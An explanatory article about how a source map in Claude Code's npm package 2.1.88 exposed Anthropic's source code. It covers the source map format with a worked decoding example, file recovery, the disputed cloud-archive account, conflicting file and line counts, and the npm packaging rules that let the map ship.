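# How a source map in Claude Code npm version 2.1.88 exposed Anthropic's source code

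## What was published on 31 March 2026?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code, its program for writing software with AI, and left a large debugging file inside it. Anyone could use the file to recover the program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, which Anthropic does not publish. Within hours, copies of the code were on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and attributed it to human error.

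### The program and the model

Claude Code is a coding agent. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands to carry it out. Anthropic opened it to the general public in May 2025.

Claude Code is an ordinary program that usually runs on the user's own computer. It is separate from Claude, the large language model that processes the user's requests and determines what to do. Claude runs on servers that belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. As Anthropic's *Data usage* page explains, Claude Code sends the user's prompts to the model over the network, and the model's output comes back the same way. Anthropic's glossary describes the relation this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." "Inside" is figurative, since the model is never on the user's machine.

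Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Claude might first request that the test suite be run. Claude Code runs it on the user's computer and sends back the error messages. Claude then requests a search for the relevant source files, reads them, requests an edit, and has the tests run again to check the edit. Claude uses each result to decide the next step, and the cycle can continue for dozens of actions.

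The leaked code was Claude Code's harness, which supplies the model's tools and asks the user's permission before certain actions. The harness also controls what the model sees, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent ahead of the conversation with every request. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness has it condensed into a summary. A well-engineered harness makes the same model more useful, and *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) attributed at least some of Claude Code's capabilities to the harness and not to the model.

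### How a public program can have private source code

Claude Code is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, the language of web pages. JavaScript programmers get much of their software from the npm registry, which npm describes as "a large public database of JavaScript software". Software in the registry comes in packages. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a package as a folder that holds a program and a description file, package.json, or a compressed archive of such a folder. Each release has a name and a version number. Claude Code's package is named @anthropic-ai/claude-code, where the part before the slash identifies the organisation that owns it.

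A developer who installs a package receives the whole archive and can open every file in it, including files that the program never uses. The registry also offers private packages, which only chosen people can download, but a product for the general public needs a public package. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* page gave npm as the way to install Claude Code. By the time of the leak, Anthropic recommended a separate installer, but the npm package was still available.

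Claude Code is distributed publicly, but it is not open source, which would mean publishing its source code under a licence that lets others change and reuse it. On its *Legal and compliance* page, Anthropic reserves all rights and makes use of the program subject to its terms. Companies that preinstall Claude Code in their own products must leave it unmodified. Besides these legal limits on what people may do with the program, two changes made to the code before publication make it very hard to read, which limits what people can learn from it.

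The first is bundling. Programmers divide a large program into many files, so that each file deals with one job and a newcomer can find their way around. A tool called a bundler merges these files, along with any third-party libraries the program relies on, into a single JavaScript file, the bundle. In Claude Code's case the bundle is cli.js. The second change is minification, which shortens the code by removing comments and spacing and replacing long names with short ones. A small invented example shows what goes missing. A programmer might write this in TypeScript:

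```ts
// Ask the user before any command that deletes files
function needsApproval(command: string): boolean {
  const deletesFiles = command.startsWith("rm ");
  return deletesFiles;
}
```

After conversion to JavaScript and minification, this is left:

```js
function a(b){return b.startsWith("rm ")}
```

Both versions behave identically. (The command "rm" deletes files on many systems.) But the comment is gone, along with the names that told a reader what the function was for and the type notes "string" and "boolean". Types are TypeScript's main addition to JavaScript. They help programmers catch mistakes, but the program can run without them. Across hundreds of thousands of lines, these losses make an organised codebase very slow for a person to understand.

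Minification is not encryption, because any computer that can run minified code can also display it. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes a little too far in describing a bundler as scrambling source files and a source map as the key that decodes them. Text in quotation marks, like the "rm " above, stays intact because the program needs it, and so do many of the instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, since the prompts were readable in the program and the rest was there as minified JavaScript. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, which relied on TechCrunch for this, outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and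 Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

The commenter is right about access and, it seems to me, too quick about effort.

InfoQ calls the original TypeScript, with its variable names, comments and module structure, "a qualitatively different level of exposure". The example above supports this, because a reader can work out what the minified line does but has to guess why it is there.

A source map is a file that links positions in a bundle to positions in the original source files, so that a programmer can trace an error in the bundle's shortened code back to the line that caused it. It can also contain the full text of those files, in which case anyone who has the map can read the source code.

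### Version 2.1.88

Version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code npm package included a source map alongside the bundle. SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) identifies the file as cli.js.map. VentureBeat (2026) reports that it was 59.8 MB and that the package was released on the morning of 31 March. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, but time zones may explain the difference.

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, made the discovery public on X at 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time on 31 March, writing that the source code "has been leaked via a map file in their npm registry". The post linked to an archive of the original TypeScript, which had nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

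Anthropic told several news outlets that day that a Claude Code release had "included some internal source code", and attributed this to a packaging error. It also withdrew the version from npm. A release without source maps replaced it, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026).

The package did not contain Claude itself. Nolan reported that the leak did not expose the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Claude Code reaches the model over the network, so it doesn't need a copy. Someone with the complete source could rebuild the harness, but would still have to connect it to a model, either Claude through an account or a model from another company.

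Anthropic also said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The claim about customer data is easy to believe because Anthropic builds one package per version for all customers, before any of them has used it, so their conversations would not ordinarily end up in it. The claim about credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, is less certain because programmers sometimes leave them in source code by mistake, and the assurance that none were exposed comes from Anthropic itself. SOCRadar, a security company, wrote in the first days after the leak that there was no public evidence of stolen user data or of a break-in to Anthropic's servers.

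### What Claude Code was worth to Anthropic

The leak affected one of Anthropic's most important products at a time of very fast growth. On 12 February, about seven weeks before the leak, Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion funding round and reported that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is a projection of a full year's revenue from a short recent period, often a month, so the figure does not mean that Claude Code had earned $2.5 billion.

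In the same announcement, Anthropic put the whole company's run-rate at $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for a little under a fifth. Claude Code's weekly active users had doubled since 1 January and its business subscriptions had quadrupled. ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help 'fuel' frontier AI research* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave no precise number of users. Anthropic also cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub.

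By March the company-wide figure was out of date. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion* cites a Bloomberg report of 3 March, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's run-rate had topped $19 billion. On 7 April, a week after the leak, LatestLY (2026) carried a statement from Anthropic that put it above $30 billion. Reports of the leak tended to give the $19 billion alongside the $2.5 billion for Claude Code, but the two figures are about three weeks apart, so dividing the smaller by the larger would probably understate Claude Code's share.

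Right after the Claude Code figure, VentureBeat says that enterprise customers account for 80% of "its" revenue, which is also easy to misread as Claude Code's revenue. The 80% matches the figure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in January for the whole company. For Claude Code alone, Anthropic's February announcement says only that enterprise use brought in more than half of revenue.

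These are a private company's own numbers, and some commentators distrust them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, replied in May that Anthropic had published its revenue figures when announcing funding rounds, where lying to investors would be securities fraud. That argument applies to the $2.5 billion and $14 billion figures but not to the $19 billion, which came from Bloomberg's sources. Anthropic's higher figure in April does make the $19 billion plausible.

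It is harder to say how much of this revenue depended on keeping the code private. Nolan noted that a competitor could study the harness to improve its own products. Axios considered the plans more valuable than the code, because the files included dozens of unreleased features that looked finished. VentureBeat made the largest claim, a "$2.5 billion boost in collective intelligence" for rival developers, but this treats the product's revenue as the value of its source code. Customers pay for a working service that runs on Claude, and reading the files doesn't give a rival the model or the customers.

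OpenAI's conduct also suggests that a harness can be part of a successful business without being secret. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* notes that OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of the harness of Codex, its rival coding agent. According to eWeek, a company that does this is betting that its advantage lies in the model, the pace of development and distribution, while a company that keeps its harness closed regards it as one of its main assets. Anthropic had kept its harness closed, so by its own judgment it had something to lose if the code became public.

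The leak also damaged Anthropic's reputation. Businesses that use Claude Code give it access to their private code, and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) argued that the leak undermined the case for trusting Anthropic with it. The packaging error did not expose any customer's code, but more than half of Claude Code's revenue came from enterprises, so a reputation for handling code carefully was commercially valuable.

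## How does a source map let anyone rebuild the original code?

When a source map contains the full text of the original files, a reader only has to copy that text out to recover the code. Much of the rest of the map is position data for debugging tools.

### What source maps are for

Suppose a program crashes on a customer's computer and the error report gives the position as line 1, column 48,210 of the bundle. Minified code is often a single very long line, so this position is nearly useless to a person. A tool can use the map to convert it to, for example, line 12 of retry.ts, where the programmer finds the faulty code with its original names.

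Browsers make the same conversion while a program is running. *Debug your original code instead of deployed with source maps*, by Kearney, Bakaus and Emelianova, explains that Chrome runs the minified code but shows the programmer the original files. When the programmer picks a line in an original file where the program should pause, Chrome stops at the matching place in the minified code.

A debugger usually finds the map through a comment at the end of the bundle:

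```js
//# sourceMappingURL=app.js.map
```

The program runs the same without this comment. A company that wants readable error reports but private source code can leave out the comment and upload the map to an error-monitoring service with restricted access. Rspack's *Devtool*, a documentation page for a bundler, recommends this, but warns that leaving out the comment doesn't protect a map on a public server. The comment hardly matters in an npm package, because users receive every file and can easily recognise cli.js.map next to cli.js.

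### A two-line program and its map

The rules of the format are in Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026), a draft of the standard known as ECMA-426. They are easiest to follow on a tiny program. Here is an invented TypeScript file, src/payments/retry.ts:

```ts
// A fourth retry would make the bank block the card
const maxRetryCount = 3;
```

Minification turns it into a bundle, app.js, with one line of code and the linking comment:

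```js
let a=3;
//# sourceMappingURL=app.js.map
```

(A real minifier might go further and write 3 directly wherever the program uses the constant.) The source map, app.js.map, looks like this:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "app.js",
  "sources": ["src/payments/retry.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// A fourth retry would make the bank block the card\nconst maxRetryCount = 3;\n"],
  "names": ["maxRetryCount"],
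  "mappings": "AACA,IAAMA,EAAgB"
}
```

This is JSON, a text format for labelled data that practically every programming language can read. The version is always 3, because the format had two earlier designs and its version number hasn't changed since the third. The "file" field is the name of the bundle, and "sources" lists the paths of the original files. This example has only one, but a large program can have thousands. The "names" field lists original names that the mappings can refer to, such as the one the minifier shortened to "a".

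A source map can leak code through its "sourcesContent" field, which holds the text of each original file, in the same order as the paths in "sources". A "\n" marks a line break, and apart from such markers the text is exactly what the programmer typed, including comments.

This field is optional. Ecma International describes it as a list of texts "used when the source cannot be hosted", meaning when a debugger has no server from which to fetch the original files. If the field is missing, a debugger can try to load the files from the paths in "sources". Including the text avoids this step, and some tools do so by default. The bundler Rolldown includes it unless the programmer turns on an option to leave it out, according to Rolldown's *sourcemapExcludeSources*. The TypeScript compiler adds the text only if the programmer asks for it.

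### How the map records positions

The "mappings" string is a compressed list of segments, each linking one point in the bundle to one point in an original file. Commas separate the segments, and semicolons separate the lines of the bundle. The example needs no semicolons because only its first line contains code.

A segment that points to original code has four or five numbers, in this order:

- the column in the bundle
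- the source file, as a place in the "sources" list
- the line in that file
- the column in that line
- the original name, as a place in the "names" list, if there is one

Counting starts from zero, so the second line of retry.ts is line 1. Each number is stored as the difference from the previous value of the same kind, which keeps the numbers small. The bundle column restarts from zero on every new line of the bundle, while the other values carry over.

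The letters encode these differences in base64 VLQ (variable-length quantity). Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63: A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 are 52 to 61, + is 62, and / is 63. In binary, each of these numbers takes six bits. The leftmost bit is 1 if the difference continues in the next character. In the first character of a difference, the rightmost bit is 1 if the difference is negative. That leaves four bits for the value in the first character and five in any later one.

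The second segment begins with the letters IAAM. "I" stands for 8, or 001000 in binary. The leftmost 0 means that the number ends with this letter, the rightmost 0 means that it is positive, and the four bits between them, 0100, make 4. "A" stands for 0, which also decodes to 0. "M" stands for 12, or 001100, whose middle bits, 0110, make 6. IAAM therefore decodes to 4, 0, 0, 6, which means four columns forward in the bundle, the same file, the same line, and six columns forward in the original. Those are the lengths of "let " and "const ", including the spaces, so the segment links the "a" in the bundle to the start of maxRetryCount in the original. The segment's fifth letter, another "A", gives 0, which refers to the first entry in "names".

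Four bits can only hold values up to 15, so the number 16 needs two characters, "gB". The "g" stands for 32, or 100000 in binary. Its leftmost bit is 1, so another character follows, and its four value bits are all 0. The "B" stands for 1, or 000001. Its leftmost bit is 0, so the number ends there, and its value is 1. Since the first character covers 0 to 15, each unit in the second is worth 16, and the total is 0 + 1 × 16 = 16. The specification's example, "iB", equals 17 because the value bits of "i" equal 1.

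The whole string decodes like this:

| Segment | Differences | Column in app.js | Place in retry.ts | What it links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACA | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | line 1, column 0 | let → const |
| IAAMA | 4, 0, 0, 6, 0 | 4 | line 1, column 6 | a → maxRetryCount |
| EAAgB | 2, 0, 0, 16 | 6 | line 1, column 22 | 3 → 3 |

The 1 in the first segment skips the comment on line 0, and no later segment refers back to it. Nothing in the bundle corresponds to a comment, so a debugger doesn't need the comment's position.

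Some positions in the bundle have no segment of their own. For these, under the specification, a tool uses the last segment before that position. Column 5 of app.js, the equals sign, has no segment, so the tool uses the one for column 4 and returns maxRetryCount, which is close enough to find a mistake.

Negative numbers appear as soon as a program has a second line of code. TypeScript's *inlineSources*, a page about the compiler option that adds the original text to the map, shows a compiled two-line program with its map attached. The segment for the second line is AACxB, which decodes to 0, 0, 1, −24. The previous segment pointed to column 24 of the first original line, so the −24 returns to column 0 of the second.

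Source maps use VLQ encoding to reduce file size. In tests on Google Calendar, the encoding made them 50% smaller than source maps in the previous version of the format.

web.dev's *What are source maps?* calls "mappings" the most important part of a source map. For a debugger that is true. Someone who only wants the source code can ignore it, because however carefully they decode the string, they get nothing but numbers.

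### Recovering the files

When "sourcesContent" is present, recovery has three steps: read the JSON, pair each path with the text in the same place in the other list, and save each text under its path. In Python, a common programming language, the job takes a few lines:

```python
import json, pathlib

source_map = json.load(open("app.js.map"))
for path, text in zip(source_map["sources"], source_map["sourcesContent"]):
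    if text is not None:
        target = pathlib.Path("recovered") / path
        target.parent.mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
        target.write_text(text)
```

For the example, this creates a folder called recovered containing src/payments/retry.ts, with both of the file's original lines. The program never uses "mappings". A modern computer would take seconds to process thousands of files this way.

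In a real map, the paths are often relative to the map's own location and can begin with "../", which means "one folder up", so a careful script removes that part to avoid writing files outside the recovery folder. A bundle's map also tends to include the third-party libraries that the bundler merged in. These are usually easy to set aside because their paths contain "node_modules", the name of the folder where npm installs them. The format also has an optional field, "ignoreList", that marks third-party files so that debuggers can skip them.

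A person can also rebuild the original code in a browser, without writing a script. Mozilla's *Use a source map* says that the map enables the browser "to reconstruct the original source", which takes little work if the map contains the original text. Firefox then lists the original file in its debugger like any other.

In the blog post *The Claude Code Source Leak*, alex000kim, a daily user of the program, wrote that the map in Claude Code 2.1.88 contained "the full, readable source code". heise online reported instead that the file apparently "pointed to" TypeScript sources that people could download. The format allows either, since an entry in "sources" can be a web address.

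### A map without the text

Without "sourcesContent", the map in the example would still show a stranger that the program has a file called src/payments/retry.ts and that something in it is called maxRetryCount. Rspack has a setting that produces such maps. According to Rspack, they keep the original filenames, folder structure and positions. That is enough for error reports if the company can look up the line in its own source files.

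A reader who combines such a map with the bundle can recover somewhat more. The segment IAAMA links "a" to maxRetryCount, so a tool could restore the name and produce `let maxRetryCount=3;`. Every segment that points to original code also identifies a source file, so a tool could split a large bundle and sort the pieces roughly into the original folders. How well this works depends on the software that made the map. For example, the map on TypeScript's page has an empty "names" list, so it provides no names to restore.

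| Detail of the example | Bundle alone | Map with the text | Map without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value 3 | yes | yes | no |
| The name maxRetryCount | no | yes | yes, if the tool recorded it |
| The comment about the bank | no | yes | no |
| The path src/payments/retry.ts | no | yes | yes |
| Line and column positions in retry.ts | no | yes | yes |

Mappings can also have gaps. web.dev's example program stores the word "Hello" in a variable called greet and then uses the variable in a sentence. The minifier puts "Hello" straight into the sentence and drops the variable, so no mapping refers to greet. A reader with only the bundle and the mappings would have no reason to suspect that greet had existed, but the original text still has the line that creates it.

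A source map can be much larger when it includes the original source text. In 2020, the bundler esbuild gained an option to omit this text, which is stored in the "sourcesContent" field. esbuild's *Changelog* (2020) describes that field as the largest part of a source map.

### What recovery cannot return

A source map covers a single build and doesn't include the code's history. Programmers normally keep that history in a version control system, which records every change, its author and often the reason for it. Someone who recovers the files from a map can read a function as it was in that build but can't see what it replaced or who wrote it, unless a comment mentions it.

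The map also covers only files that went into the bundle. Automated tests, internal documents and programs that run on the company's servers would normally be missing. Files that contain only type definitions would often be missing too, because they produce no code when TypeScript is converted to JavaScript. A programmer can also tell a bundler to leave out certain libraries. In an example from the documentation of Bun, the JavaScript toolkit that Claude Code is built on, the bundle keeps the line that imports a library called zod but none of zod's code. Someone rebuilding the program could easily get a public library such as zod, but a private one would be much harder to replace.

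Build settings are missing too, including the instructions that tell the bundler where to start and what to leave out. Some of these settings change the code. Bun, for example, can replace a reference to an environment variable with its value, so that `process.env.FOO` in the source becomes `"bar"` in the bundle. The recovered source would then show only the variable's name, and a reader would have to look in the bundle for its value. The recovered code is still readable, but it will often fail to build until someone writes new settings and replaces the missing files.

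A source map can reveal code that is missing from the program customers run. Bundlers delete code that can never run, and Bun does this by default. If a company writes a feature for its own staff and switches it off in the public build, the bundler may remove the feature's code as unreachable. But "sourcesContent" holds the original text of a file, so if any part of that file is in the bundle, the map can still contain the deleted feature.

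### Reading the minified code instead

In the September 2025 talk *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, Zechner (2025) showed how to read Claude Code's minified bundle and change the program. Zechner, a developer and heavy user of Claude Code, ran cli.js through a formatter, which restores line breaks and indentation, and opened the result in an ordinary code editor. Zechner's script also found and disabled a check that made Claude Code exit when someone tried to examine it with a debugger, after which the program could run under one.

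Minification doesn't change text in quotation marks, so a reader can also search the bundle for an error message or a command name and study the code around it. Many names also survive, because a minifier can't safely rename things that other software refers to, such as built-in JavaScript functions or the fields in a message to a server. The bundle may well be enough for someone with a narrow question, such as how one command works.

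A formatter can't restore the original names or the division into files. Language models have made this much less of an obstacle because they can read a minified function, explain it and suggest sensible names. A good model might guess from the surrounding code that "a" in the example limits the number of retries, and call it retryLimit, which for most purposes would be as useful as the original name.

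No amount of skill will recover the comment about the bank, though, or any code that the bundler deleted.

For example, Amplifying's analysis of the leaked files describes a list of 495 entries, built into Claude Code, that names outside tools and affects how the program displays them. The program needs those names to run, so a patient reader could have found them in the bundle. Amplifying also reported that comments in the source sort the entries into 40 labelled groups, and that classifyForCollapse.ts marks six of the labels as services hosted by claude.ai. A comment in main.tsx suggests that Datadog, a monitoring service, might be a seventh. Amplifying could find these comments only in the original text.

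## Was the code in the map file or in a cloud archive, and how much was there?

The code was in the map file. People who unpacked the package found the text of every original file in the map's "sourcesContent" field, so they could recover the program without downloading anything else. Many news reports said instead that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. A cloud archive did exist, but its owner is unknown.

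### Two accounts of the same file

Axios reported that the debugging file "pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage". InfoQ (2026) identified the storage as R2, a service from the internet company Cloudflare that keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. The security company Zscaler wrote that people had downloaded the code from "Anthropic's own Cloudflare R2 bucket". *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a digest of online discussion, added that the archive required no login. In *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps*, on the technology site Slashdot, Martin gave a slightly different account, in which the map exposed only a list of files, all of them publicly accessible on R2.

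Nolan did not mention an archive and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have uploaded the original code to npm itself. Trend Micro, another security company, wrote that the map's sourcesContent field exposed the code.

The best evidence comes from people who opened the map file. ecosyste.ms' *Claude Code 2.1.88 Source Restored* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of public software projects, describes a GitHub repository where one of them posted the results. The repository's owner downloaded version 2.1.88 with npm's own command, unpacked it, and ran a short recovery script on the map. The map had 4,756 source entries, all with text, and the script wrote 4,756 files without fetching anything from R2.

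codeKK's *claude-code-sourcemap* describes a second extraction that also produced 4,756 files from sourcesContent. ecosyste.ms lists a third repository, whose owner reports working from the npm package, its source map and public discussion of them, without access to private material.

These descriptions come from the repository owners, who had just republished another company's code, but the descriptions agree. The owner of the first repository also compared it with another person's extraction using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The two copies of cli.js.map were identical, and so were all 1,902 files that the two main source folders had in common. It is therefore unlikely that either person altered the code, though both copies could have come from the same download. SOCRadar's screenshots of the published package's contents also support the descriptions,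 since they list cli.js.map beside cli.js.

Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* notes that after the leak, jsDelivr, a service that distributes copies of npm packages, still showed version 2.1.88 but had no obvious entry for the map. Penligent points out that this doesn't disprove the earlier exposure, because a later listing can't show what was available on 31 March.

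### Where the archive claim came from

The two accounts could both be true, because a map could contain the code and also mention an archive. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* took this position. It described the archive as a second path to the same material for anyone who had missed the npm package, and cited the technology news site The Register for this.

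SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, a summary of The Register's report, attributes the claim to Shou, who made the leak public. The post on X blamed a map file and included a link. Daring Fireball quotes Ars Technica, which described it as "a link to an archive containing the files" without naming an owner. According to Penligent, the address included r2.dev/src.zip.

As quoted in news reports, the post did not say that the link came from the map. The claim probably began when a reporter assumed that it did, and that an archive mentioned in Anthropic's package belonged to Anthropic. However, Shou may have told The Register more than the post contained.

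*Inside Claude Code* gives a conflicting account, in which Shou found the map, decoded the files and published them. If that is right, the archive was Shou's own. But the article doesn't explain the basis for this account, so it can't settle the question.

### What the address shows

The link is weak evidence of who owned the archive. According to Cloudflare's *Public buckets*, one of the two ways a customer can make a bucket public is to connect their own domain, which must belong to the same Cloudflare account as the bucket. An address ending in anthropic.com would therefore have been good evidence that the archive was Anthropic's.

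The other way is to use an address ending in r2.dev, a domain that Cloudflare manages for all its customers. An older Cloudflare page, *Create Public Buckets on R2*, describes this address as "generated after you set up your bucket". Anthropic, Shou or anyone else with a Cloudflare account could have had one. The filename src.zip doesn't help identify the owner either, since "src" is the usual abbreviation for source code.

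The archive could plausibly have been Anthropic's. Buckets are private by default, and a customer has to select "Enable" and then type "allow" to open one at an r2.dev address. Cloudflare intends these addresses for testing, so a developer at Anthropic might have opened a bucket to share test builds and forgotten about it. Penligent notes that visitors can't list the contents of a public bucket, so an outsider would have needed the exact address, which a stray debugging file might have contained.

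However, none of the reports that describe a pointer in the map quotes it. A bundler would also have little reason to write one, because in the source map format a web address in "sources" identifies a single original file, and a debugger would have no use for a zip of the whole project.

The script used in the extraction that ecosyste.ms describes removed any leading "../" or "./" from each path and saved the file under what remained. A web address would have created a folder called "https:", but the repository's description shows only the folders src, vendor and node_modules. It therefore seems that no entry in "sources" pointed to cloud storage. The archive's address could still appear elsewhere in the map, such as in the text of a source file. Anyone with the map could check by searching it for "r2.dev".

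Neither Shou nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly who uploaded the archive. Anthropic's statement did not mention an archive, which is consistent with a leak through the map file alone, but the company might also have had reasons not to mention an open bucket.

The simpler and more likely explanation is that Shou, or someone working with Shou, extracted the files from the map, compressed them and uploaded the result to share it. The other explanation requires a second mistake by Anthropic, in a different system, and a pointer that no report has shown. Without Cloudflare's account records or a statement from the uploader, who owned the Cloudflare account remains unknown.

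The exposure would have been greater if the bucket was Anthropic's. In that case, withdrawing the package from npm would have left the same code available at a second address until someone closed the bucket, and "a release packaging issue" would describe only part of what went wrong.

### One map, two sizes

Zscaler and Trend Micro give the size of the map as 59.8 MB, while CodePawl's *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* and skills.sh's *Claude Code 2.1.88 Source Recovery* (2026) give 57 MB. These are almost certainly the same file, measured in different units. A megabyte is strictly a million bytes, but some software, including Windows, uses "MB" for units of 1,048,576 bytes (properly mebibytes, or MiB), and 59.8 million bytes is 57.0 of those units.

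### How many files?

In the comparison described by ecosyste.ms, 1,902 of the 4,756 entries (40%) were in src, the folder that holds Claude Code itself. The other 2,854 were in vendor and node_modules, and most of these would be third-party libraries, many of which anyone could already download. Using 4,756 as the size of the leak would overstate the number of Anthropic's files by a factor of about 2.5.

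Other reports give slightly different numbers for the first-party files. codeKK's figure is 1,884, but it includes only files ending in .ts or .tsx, the usual endings for TypeScript. Since src had 1,902 files, at least 18 must have had another ending, such as .js for plain JavaScript.

VentureBeat and Zscaler give 1,906 files, four more than the folder count. Neither explains the figure, and Zscaler attributes it to "online publications". The extra four might be files in the vendor folder, where projects commonly keep outside code. Copies on GitHub can also differ from the package because people added to them. The extraction used for the hash comparison had 28 files that weren't in the map. The "about 1,900" in many news reports is accurate despite these small differences.

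### How many lines?

The number of lines is much less certain. Most reports put it at or near 512,000, but *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, gives 600,000, and other figures differ even more.

| Lines | Reported by | Basis given for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 163,318 | *Claude Code Source Leak* | none |
| about 500,000 | Nolan, Axios | none |
| over 512,000 | heise online | description of a copy on GitHub |
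| about 513,000 | Zscaler | "online publications" |
| 600,000 | Engineer's Codex | none |
| about 700,000 | skills.sh | a restored copy of the code |

The three middle figures are probably one number with different rounding. heise online is the most specific about its origin, attributing it to the GitHub repository that first mirrored the code. The figure may well be right, but the many reports that repeat it are not independent counts. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, also cites press coverage for "roughly 512,000 lines" and uses the figure as evidence of how large a commercial coding agent can become.

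The count of 163,318 is too low to be the same code without blank lines and comments, because 68% of the 512,000 lines would then have to be blank or comments, which would be extraordinary. It may cover only some of the files. The same digest mentions "64,464 lines with zero automated tests" without explaining how this relates to its larger figure. Its reliability is doubtful because it also states that an Anthropic employee put the source in the public domain, a claim that does not appear in Axios, one of its listed sources.

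The higher counts are also hard to explain. Including the libraries would raise the total, but skills.sh describes its 700,000 lines as TypeScript, and codeKK's count implies that there is little TypeScript outside Claude Code's own files. Different tools and added files might explain part of the gap.

Some reports also gave line counts for single files that are far too high. VentureBeat describes "a 46,000-line query engine", and Martin's summary gives 29,000 lines for the base definition of Claude Code's tools. CodePawl lists the same numbers as file sizes, with 46K for QueryEngine.ts and 29K for Tool.ts. It also lists main.tsx at 785K, which would be longer than any published count for the entire program if K meant thousands of lines. K must therefore mean kilobytes, and the two line counts are almost certainly misread file sizes. At a typical 40 characters per line, a 46-kilobyte file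 would have about 1,150 lines.

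## How did the source map get into the package?

Outsiders can infer from the package that Anthropic's build produced a source map and that nothing removed or excluded it before the upload. Many articles also blamed either a line missing from a configuration file or a bug in Bun. The missing line is a guess, and the bug is in a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

### From source files to the registry

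An npm release starts with the build, in which the bundler writes the bundle to a folder. Its settings determine whether it also makes a source map. Bun has four settings for this:

- "none" makes no map.
- "linked" writes a .js.map file beside the bundle and adds the comment that points to it.
- "external" writes the file without that comment.
- "inline" puts the whole map at the end of the bundle.

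npm then chooses which files in the folder belong in the package, packs them into a compressed archive and uploads it. The command `npm publish` does all of this in one go, so a developer can publish an archive without ever seeing a list of its contents.

npm's starting point is that every file belongs. npm's *Developers* guide warns that "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default". A developer can narrow the choice with a "files" list in package.json, which names what goes in, or with a file called .npmignore, which names what stays out. If there is no .npmignore, npm uses .gitignore, the list of files that the version control system Git should leave alone.

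A few files are exempt from these choices. According to npm's *package.json* page, a package always contains package.json, the README, the licence and the program file named in the "bin" field. It never contains .npmrc, a settings file that can hold login details. Source maps are in neither group, and many open-source packages include them on purpose to help users debug.

Suppose a release folder contains README.md, cli.js, cli.js.map and this package.json:

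```json
{
  "name": "example-agent",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "bin": { "agent": "cli.js" }
}
```

With no "files" list and no ignore file, npm packs all four files, including the map. Adding one setting keeps the map out:

```json
{
  "name": "example-agent",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "bin": { "agent": "cli.js" },
  "files": ["cli.js"]
}
```

Other arrangements are easier to get wrong. In the last three rows of this table, the bundler puts both cli.js and cli.js.map in a subfolder called dist.

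| "files" list | Ignore files | Does the map go in? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes |
| none | .npmignore with `*.map` | no |
| none | .gitignore with `*.map` | no |
| none | .gitignore with `*.map`, .npmignore with only `tests/` | yes |
| `["cli.js"]` | none | no |
| `["dist"]` | none | yes |
| `["dist"]` | .npmignore with `*.map` in the main folder | yes |
| `["dist"]` | .npmignore with `*.map` inside dist | no |

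In the fourth row, a developer has added an .npmignore file to exclude some tests. This makes npm disregard .gitignore, which was the only thing keeping the source map out of the package.

Some of the advice published after the leak is wrong about the rows with dist. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* recommends a "files" list that names dist/ and says this excludes source maps. But *Files & Ignores*, a guide on GitHub, explains that naming a folder includes everything in it. Bun writes a separate map into the same folder as the bundle, so a developer who followed this advice could publish the same kind of file that Anthropic did. Adding `*.map` to an .npmignore in the main folder wouldn't help, because npm gives the "files" list priority there.

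### Did someone forget a line in .npmignore?

*Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* states as fact that an engineer forgot to put `*.map` in `.npmignore`, and NodeSource also blames the missing line. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) allows for a second possibility, that someone left source maps on in the build.

Nobody could learn from the package how the source map got into it. npm leaves .npmignore itself out of the archive, so a person who downloaded version 2.1.88 couldn't tell whether Anthropic had one or what it contained.

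Anthropic's public package.json files for version 2.1.41, an earlier release in the same series, and the older version 1.0.122 have no "files" list. If 2.1.88 also had none, npm would have packed everything in the release folder that an ignore file didn't exclude.

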